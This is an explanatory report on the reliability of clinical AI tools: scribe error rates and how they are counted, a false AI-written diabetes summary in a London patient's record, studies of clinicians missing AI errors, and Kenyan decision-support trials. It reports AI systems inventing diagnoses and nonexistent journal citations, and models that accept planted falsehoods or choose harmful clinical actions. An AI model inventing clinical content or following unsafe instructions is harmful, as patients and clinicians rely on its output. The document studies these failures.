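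Under the strict rule, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of the suspected inventions but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A model can determine whether a line in the note appears in the transcript, but identifying an omission requires judging what belongs in a note. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found the supposedly missing fact elsewhere in the note in ten of them. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in audits where people did the counting, and Ontario's evaluators also found omission the most common fault. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that models asked to check notes perform near chance at detecting what is missing. The study's low share of omissions therefore probably reflects how the errors were counted more than how the scribes performed.

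A vendor could truthfully advertise the same 115 notes as 72% free of error or as 3.5% free of error, depending on the rule for counting errors. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's team that cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. Another vendor published a figure of 90.2% for information captured, which counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical. A manager shown only the 9.1% would not know about the 35.2%. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict rule, the share of candidate errors upheld was four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient rule it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C changed places.

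The manager's rule for when checking pays works only if the error rate and the loss per error describe the same errors. The lenient review found 8.9 errors per note. A manager who assigned each one the $5,000 loss used earlier for a serious error would conclude that the errors in an average note cost more than $44,000. The opposite mistake, combining a strict error rate with the cost of a typical small slip, is easier to miss and makes almost any check look wasteful.

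NHS England tells organisations in its guidance to obtain their supplier's rate of errors and omissions but, according to Fox and colleagues, sets no standard for calculating it. They recommend that buyers ask to see how a vendor calculated its rate, then run a published method on their own consultations. Their own method cost about $530 in model fees for the 565 notes, or less than a dollar each, which is cheap enough to repeat after every software update. However, they ran it only once and don't know how much the result would vary between runs on the same notes. The sample also needs to be large enough to compare products. The strict rate for the 115 notes had a margin of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products that differ by ten points.

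### Notes that people write

The study has no clinicians' notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether AI scribes do worse than doctors. Other researchers have made that comparison, each counting errors differently.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 notes written by GPT-4, mostly from the same collection of acted British consultations that Fox and colleagues later used. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something invented. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% were relevant but missing from the notes. The doctors classed 84 inventions and 286 omissions as major, meaning that they could change a diagnosis or treatment. This is about 0.8 major errors per note, even though the percentages per sentence are low.

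Error counts varied widely around the average, depending on which version of the instructions the model received. One version produced two major errors in 25 notes. Another, which had the model list the facts before writing as an apparent precaution, produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with four for a simpler version. A vendor could make this kind of change in an ordinary update.

Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. Those notes contained slightly more inventions than the model's but fewer omissions. The researchers conclude that their best versions beat human error rates, but they took those rates from an earlier study with different reviewers. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

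Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used 97 recordings of real outpatient visits. Specialists who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the recordings, and so did an AI scribe made by Suki, the company that employed several of the authors. Reviewers who did not know which notes were which found invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The 31% matches the headline figure in Fox and colleagues only by coincidence, since Palm's reviewers ticked a box when an inaccuracy looked invented. The 11-point gap is better evidence than either percentage, because the test may have been harsh but the same reviewers applied it to both sets of notes. They also rated the scribe's notes as more thorough and less accurate, and preferred them overall, by 47% to 39%.

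Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, judged AI scribes more harshly in 2026. They gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was for a visit about back pain with background noise, where clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and scribes 20.3, according to epocrates. NEJM Clinician adds that two of the recordings had accented speech and that in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The scribes did worst with noise and masks, according to The Hospitalist. Clinics are often noisy, so the test was fair, but it may understate how well scribes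 do in a quiet room.

Both studies used versions of the same questionnaire, in which raters score a note on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. These scores are a rough measure. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes barely correlated. Palm's raters agreed much better, though, and a gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain by disagreement alone. Notes with errors can also score well. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six scribes it tested and still rated every scribe's notes good or excellent.

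In these comparisons the clinicians worked from a recording or transcript, unlike a doctor writing notes at the end of a long day. Two smaller pieces of evidence are closer to ordinary work and more favourable to the scribes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians', though they scored slightly lower on accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as those of human scribes for adults, and worse for children. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI scribes leave out less than a busy clinician when the sound is good, but invent somewhat more. It doesn't show that either is safer overall.

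Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied notes from real patients. In summer 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% and inventions in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious. The physicians were volunteers, though, and may have overlooked some omissions.

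These errors were in drafts, so how much harm they do depends on whether doctors corrected them. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. Those drafts may not have needed changes, since the physicians had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. The differences between doctors are harder to dismiss. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The first may have had easy consultations and read every draft carefully, or may have stopped reading them, and the amount of editing isn't enough to tell which.

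None of these studies directly measured how often clinicians catch errors, but Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint that gives a hint. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the reviewer was right, the clinicians missed at least three in four faulty notes, even though they were looking for errors. The reviewer may well have been wrong about some of them, since clinicians in a related study often disagreed about whether a flagged error was genuine. Fox and colleagues call for an experiment on their own material to test which errors clinicians catch when reading at a realistic speed.

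## A false diabetes diagnosis in a London patient's record

In 2025 an employee of a London family doctor's practice noticed that an AI tool had written a false summary for a patient's record, but the summary was entered anyway. The tool, Annie, made by the British company Anima Health, processes letters and other documents that practices receive, and suggests a summary and diagnostic codes for a person to check. Nolan (2025) reviewed the records and reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

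The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, opened a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He worried briefly that he had undiagnosed diabetes, then decided it was a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked him about the diagnosis. When he said he wasn't diabetic, they went through his notes and found AI-generated summaries.

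He then asked for his full records. An entry marked "generated by Annie AI" had appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. According to the entry, he had arrived with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably caused by angina, and had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes late the previous year. It also listed several drugs he was supposedly taking, with their doses. The source document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City, with an invented postcode.

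Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the cause is unknown. The address reads like filler from a sample letter. Perhaps the model had little or no real text to work from and produced a typical hospital letter, much as some scribes fill an inaudible gap with a specific name or drug. A month earlier, Anima (2025) had said that it retained "full responsibility for transcription accuracy", but it was referring to its scribe, a different product.

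### "A one-off case of human error"

Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, Britain's public health service, told Nolan that the practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and that this was a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, an employee who condenses incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". He added that the software only makes suggestions, and that a person must review every document before anyone acts on it or files it.

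That may well be what happened, but it is a poor defence of the arrangement. The summariser recognised the error, which is usually the hard part, but one distraction was enough for it to end up in the record anyway, and distractions are common in a GP practice. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" with a system that produces completely inaccurate summaries.

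To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice it, correct it and get the corrected version into the record. If, for illustration, reviewers notice 80% of errors, properly correct 95% of those and save the right version 99% of the time, they catch about 75% of errors. Most of the missed errors are ones nobody notices, but saving the right version is the easiest step to make safe with software. The software could block the original draft from being filed once somebody starts editing it, which would probably have been enough to keep the false diagnosis out of this patient's record.

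The law relied heavily on this reviewer. Anima had registered Annie as a Class I device, and Nolan reports that tools in this category require a clinician to review their output before it enters a record. Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance on scribes, software that only summarises or suggests codes for a clinician to review now falls outside device regulation altogether, according to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* in the newsletter rationals. Annie works on documents rather than speech, but otherwise closely fits this description. The regulator can leave such software unregulated because a person will check its output, so when that person misses an error, there is little else to stop it.

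The claim that the case was a "one-off" is harder to assess. It may be true of this practice, but the man discovered the false entry only because it led to a letter about a disease he knew he didn't have. A false note about past chest pain might never have prompted a letter. The NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice even a letter like his. The RCGP, the professional body for British GPs, warned the MHRA that practices will probably under-report AI incidents unless they get clearer guidance on what counts as one, particularly when the harm is subtle or builds up slowly. The regulator has since asked practices to report every inaccuracy, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

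AI scribes are a different kind of product, but evidence from them suggests that false entries are not rare. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. In a 2026 study cited by rationals, nearly a third of the GPs who used scribes said mistakes occurred often or always, and one in seven described errors with significant or critical consequences.

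If a false entry injured someone, the practice would probably face the claim alone. Rationals summarises a June 2026 paper from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against such claims and so has an interest in the matter. The society argues that British law does not clearly treat AI systems as products, which probably shields their makers from the strict liability that applies to defective goods. Selbst worried about patients who could blame nobody because no human had been careless. In the London case somebody had made a mistake, so an injured patient could at least sue, but the company whose software produced the false diagnosis might pay nothing.

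### Doctors and nurses given bad advice

The summariser at least noticed the error. Several experiments have tested how often clinicians notice such errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the one closest to the summariser's task, in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors: one had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

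At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. For every error, then, at least four doctors edited the message but left the mistake in, so edits are weak evidence of careful review. Afterwards, 18 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

These results put the catch rate at 35% or lower. In the earlier example of a hospital group with 10,000 serious errors in its draft notes, at least 6,500 would reach patients' records at that rate, compared with 4,000 if doctors caught 60%.

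Advice on a diagnosis is harder to check than a draft message, because the doctor may not know the right answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan of how doctors handle such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

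Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the other three. So the physicians often resisted the bad advice or never looked at it. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

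Other experiments did test people working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold, and wrong support lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University ran the largest of these studies, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant rated how concerned they were about ten past intensive-care patients. Some cases came with an estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, made by a predictive algorithm rather than a language model. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The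 researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients, so a loss of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a greater loss would mean that participants were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

On these figures the tool could still be worth having. If we take the middle of each range and treat every prediction as either very right or very wrong, average performance would rise as long as the tool was right at least about two times in three. One warning system in real use seems to exceed that accuracy easily. In Northern California, 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals use software that scores every patient's risk hourly, and a study cited by the newspaper Mint found that it saves more than 500 lives a year. The Ohio State team objects to judging a tool by its average, because the average hides the patients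 whom an unaided nurse would have recognised as emergencies.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

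All these experiments made errors far more common than they would be in daily use. Errors appeared in half of the faulty set in Pakistan, 30% of the cases after the first ten in the mammogram study, and 22% of the message drafts. If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer, as research on inspectors suggests, real catch rates could be even lower. But they could also be higher, because the participants knew that no patient would suffer and had never met the people in the cases. A GP who has known a patient for years would probably notice if the record wrongly said the patient had angina.

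Reviewers did much better with notes produced by speech recognition. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The notes had so many errors that reviewers could not have expected them to be clean. This fits the idea that people check most carefully when they expect to find errors, but the notes and reviewers differed from those in the other studies in too many ways to prove it.

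### Time saved by reading less

Samir Abboud, the chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds with voice dictation. In 2024 the hospital group introduced a system that drafts the reports. Abboud now checks and corrects a draft in about 45 seconds, according to Mint.

The 30 seconds saved may have been spent only on dictation, in which case patients lose nothing. But composing a report also makes a radiologist go over the image while deciding what to write, so some of that time may have been spent looking. Only a count of missed findings before and after the change could settle the question. Speed also has medical value. Abboud told the newspaper that hundreds of patients may be waiting for a reading, and that any one of them could be dying.

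Once a tool writes the notes, most of the remaining work is reading them, so clinicians can save more time only by reading faster or reading less. Cheryl Wilkes, an internist at the same hospital group, used to spend two to three hours on records after work. She now spends half an hour checking and editing what the scribe has written. If she sees 20 patients a day (an assumed figure), she spends 90 seconds on each note. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, 20 notes would take an hour and a half, and Wilkes would save about one hour a day instead of two.

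The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* predicts that the time savings will probably disappear if clinicians check every note meticulously. In this example half the saving remains, which most doctors would gladly accept. But if a hospital has already filled the two hours with appointments, none of that time is left for checking.

Drafted messages leave less time for checking. NYU researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A clinician who spends an extra 20 seconds checking each draft for errors saves no time. Drafts can also add editing work, according to a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations reported in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient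 portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*. Mount Sinai in New York paused its drafting tool after doctors complained of too much rewriting, Mint reports. That complaint is somewhat reassuring, because doctors who rewrite drafts are reading them.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were most likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot on their minds. It also argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more credible. That is plausible. For example, Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT for case studies on implanting a defibrillator soon after heart surgery. It gave him several realistic-looking journal reports, but a colleague found that none of them existed. OpenAI told Mint that its newer models are much better on health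 questions than the version Friedman would have used. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse.

Annie's summary was easy to recognise as false because "Health City" is an absurd name. A better model would be less likely to invent a patient's history, but if it did, it would probably use a real hospital's name, and the next summariser would not have that clue.

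People also pay less attention when a system has worked well for a long time. The researchers who ran the message experiment suspect that the doctors grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. People who monitor self-driving cars from inside have the same difficulty staying alert. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge the output. Mint cites a study of doctors who had used AI for three months to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the tool was taken away, they found significantly fewer growths.

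Some doctors decide for themselves how much to check. Dean Seehusen, a family doctor in Georgia, uses a tool that draws only on vetted medical sources, and he looks up its references about a quarter of the time. He is applying the manager's rule on his own, which is reasonable if his sense of the tool's error rate is right, but a wrong answer he didn't look up wouldn't correct that sense.

### Tests of better review

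Hospitals could train reviewers, show them where each statement came from, or make them confirm that they have read the text. Researchers have tested versions of several of these measures, with mixed results.

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed some bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried giving doctors a warning. They had 72 AI-trained physicians diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour showing how far to trust the recommendation. Three language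 models from different families supplied the ratings behind the colours.

The warned physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of 1.4 to 13.9. That is roughly half the 14-point drop that bad advice caused in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough. The design doesn't separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure. The planted errors were also probably ones that other models could recognise, which would have made them easier to flag. An error that all the models share would be marked green, and a doctor who has learned to trust the colours might then check less than before.

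Explanations can do little to help people catch AI errors. In some of the Ohio State cases, the software marked the patient data relevant to its prediction, so participants could see when the data did not support it. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction itself, a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" the effect of these marks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

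The form of the explanation may matter, though. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases. AI answers with step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while answers that listed several possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can check each step against the scan, whereas a list makes a wrong answer look as though somebody has already weighed the alternatives.

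A summary is easier to support with evidence than a diagnosis, because each line should have a source in the original document. If the hospital letter in the London case was about tonsillitis, it contained no sentence about diabetes. Software could block a diagnosis from being added to a record unless it is linked to a supporting sentence in the source document. This would protect the patient even when the reviewer is distracted, though it would not stop every false entry, since a model can also misread a real sentence.

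Highlighting can't reveal an omission, so a reviewer needs a list of what may be missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that compiles one for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians judged its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 suggestions clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. The tool found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, which also reflects poorly on the summaries. Both clinicians rejected the other 109 suggestions, and a busy doctor who has to dismiss more than four in ten may start to ignore the list, as doctors do with drug warnings. The evaluation did not show whether doctors write better records when they have these suggestions.

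A compulsory sign-off, which Ontario's scribes lacked, would not have helped the London patient, because the summariser had in effect signed off the summary by saving it. Cognitive forcing, which makes people pause and reconsider, sounds more promising, although it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students in a 2014 trial cited by *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026). The trial is only indirect evidence about people who check a machine's work, because it predates language models and the students were checking their own thinking.

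Some clinicians make up their own minds before they look at the AI's answer. Anthony Cardillo, a pathologist in New York, told Mint that he and his colleagues use AI to check specimens only after reaching their own diagnosis. This gives them something to compare the output with, but saves no time on the diagnosis. The order may not matter much for accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone, which weakens the case for relying on doctors to correct it.

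Northwestern also uses AI after its radiologists have finished. Over a year it ran software on a million scans, and the software picked out 70 that the radiologists had not flagged for further review. Physicians looked at those 70 again, which perhaps took a few hours, and found five patients who needed more follow-up.

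## Kenyan clinics where a language model checked the clinician

Northwestern's software reads scans after the radiologists have finished. At Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, a language model checks almost every decision during the visit. The clinician examines the patient, writes the notes and chooses the treatment, and the model looks for mistakes in the entries. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. She then saw a yellow box on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

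This arrangement is safer in one respect than an AI scribe, whose mistakes enter the record unless somebody removes them. If Penda's tool, AI Consult, misses a clinician's mistake, or the clinician ignores its warning, the patient gets roughly the care they would have had without it. The tool can still do harm by giving bad advice or reassuring a clinician who is wrong.

### The first version, with a button

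Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year in supervised practice. In February 2024 Penda gave them a button that sent their notes to a language model and returned advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had pressed the button. By then the button used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

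The clinicians' own notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the visits, more than a third. The model invented or garbled something in only 3.4% of visits. In one case it read "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". But in 62% of visits the clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice, and in 362 visits they went ahead with a risky plan although the model had offered useful guidance.

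In 115 visits (7.8%) the advice itself was potentially harmful. By the researchers' count, 58% of the harmful advice ended up in the final notes, compared with 22% of the helpful advice. Some of this gap can be explained by mistakes that were already in the notes. When the researchers reviewed the cases flagged as most serious, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. Such a mistake stays in the notes whether or not the clinician reads the advice. The 58% therefore probably overstates how persuasive the model was, but these cases also show that the model sometimes approved clinicians' mistakes.

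### The second version, with coloured warnings

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians didn't have to ask for advice. The software sends the record so far to the model each time a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication) and moves on. The model usually answers within three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can then carry on without changing anything.

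Penda set the thresholds for these colours in the model's written instructions, with examples of each. Missing vital signs always had to produce a red warning. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because it would have forced clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically. The green tick mattered too, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

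Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the warnings. For the other half, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings would have appeared. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

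| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The paper's main results, in the last column, amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, which is a large effect for software. They imply that, by the panel's standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with the tool, and treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%, which is still roughly half of all visits.

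The panel's grades have two weaknesses. Physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better recording of the same care. Better recording is less likely to explain the fall in wrong diagnoses.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

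### Getting clinicians to respond

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and the share was about the same whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, found them mostly sound, and concluded that clinicians were not acting on them.

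Penda responded with what the paper calls active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool and coached others, and training sessions went through real cases in which a red warning had improved someone's care. Clinicians also received their own rate of unresolved red warnings and their rank among their colleagues, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so coaching can't account for the whole drop. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings started leaving more of them unresolved again towards the end.

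OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the result to the model, the design and this effort to win clinicians over, and claims that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". OpenAI sells models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the first month's figures support it.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, a difference that would add more than an hour to a day of 20 patients. The gap was widest in visits with many warnings, so clinicians probably spent the extra time dealing with them. They also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and did not fall among the others. By contrast, the doctors who used AI in colonoscopies became worse at spotting growths afterwards. The difference may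 be that Penda's clinicians had to make their own decisions before the model responded.

### Whether patients did better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Around 60% did not answer. The answers it did get may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

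The two deaths that Penda reviewed show the tool's promise and its main weakness. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The model, running without showing its output to the clinician, had produced several red warnings calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who did have the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw its warnings. This was in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen.

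A more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. Some of the authors worked for Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

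The trial counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

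WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only after the raw counts are adjusted. The adjustment is legitimate because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and only 9% of those in the other group. Still, the evidence of a benefit is weak, because it depends on the adjustment and the margin of error includes no benefit.

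The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and its results make an effect that large unlikely. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's central estimate is that the tool prevents five failures in every thousand patients. That would be well worth 4 cents a patient, but the trial can't show whether the tool achieves it.

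The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed antibiotics worth about 15 cents less per patient. That saving was more than the cost of running the model, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software.

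The physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases, and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The trial added no incentives to act on warnings, because the researchers wanted to see how the tool performed in routine use.

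Penda's clinicians accepted too little from the model, whereas doctors in the experiments on drafts and diagnostic advice accepted too much. This may be partly because both mistakes saved work, since accepting a finished draft is easier than writing one and ignoring a warning is easier than acting on it.

### What the checking model misses

A clinician who took the model's green tick to mean there was no error would miss many mistakes. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' grades. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the model had left the diagnosis red, and in 21% where it had left the diagnosis green. They found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the treatment was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour.

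The model also depended on what the clinician typed. In three of the twelve safety incidents reported during the study, it could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too early. It could flag the fast heartbeat of the boy with the stuffy nose because somebody had measured and recorded it.

False information in the record is a harder problem. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study, published in Lancet Digital Health on 9 February 2026, in which researchers from the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested nine leading models with over a million prompts. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge summaries to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. Others contained health myths from Reddit or short clinical scenarios. Several models treated the falsehoods as genuine medical guidance. If a similar model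 checked a later visit by the London patient whose record wrongly listed diabetes, it might well treat the diagnosis as correct and flag the doctor's failure to treat it.

A model that checks clinicians also needs to be able to refuse unsafe clinical instructions. Another Mount Sinai study, published in Communications Medicine on 26 September 2026, tested whether models would do this. According to Market Business News, the researchers gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 601 cases with a choice of safe and harmful actions. Most cases were variations on 50 templates, and 100 came from a database of real hospital records. The models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of responses. When the researchers added a short reminder to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety, this fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

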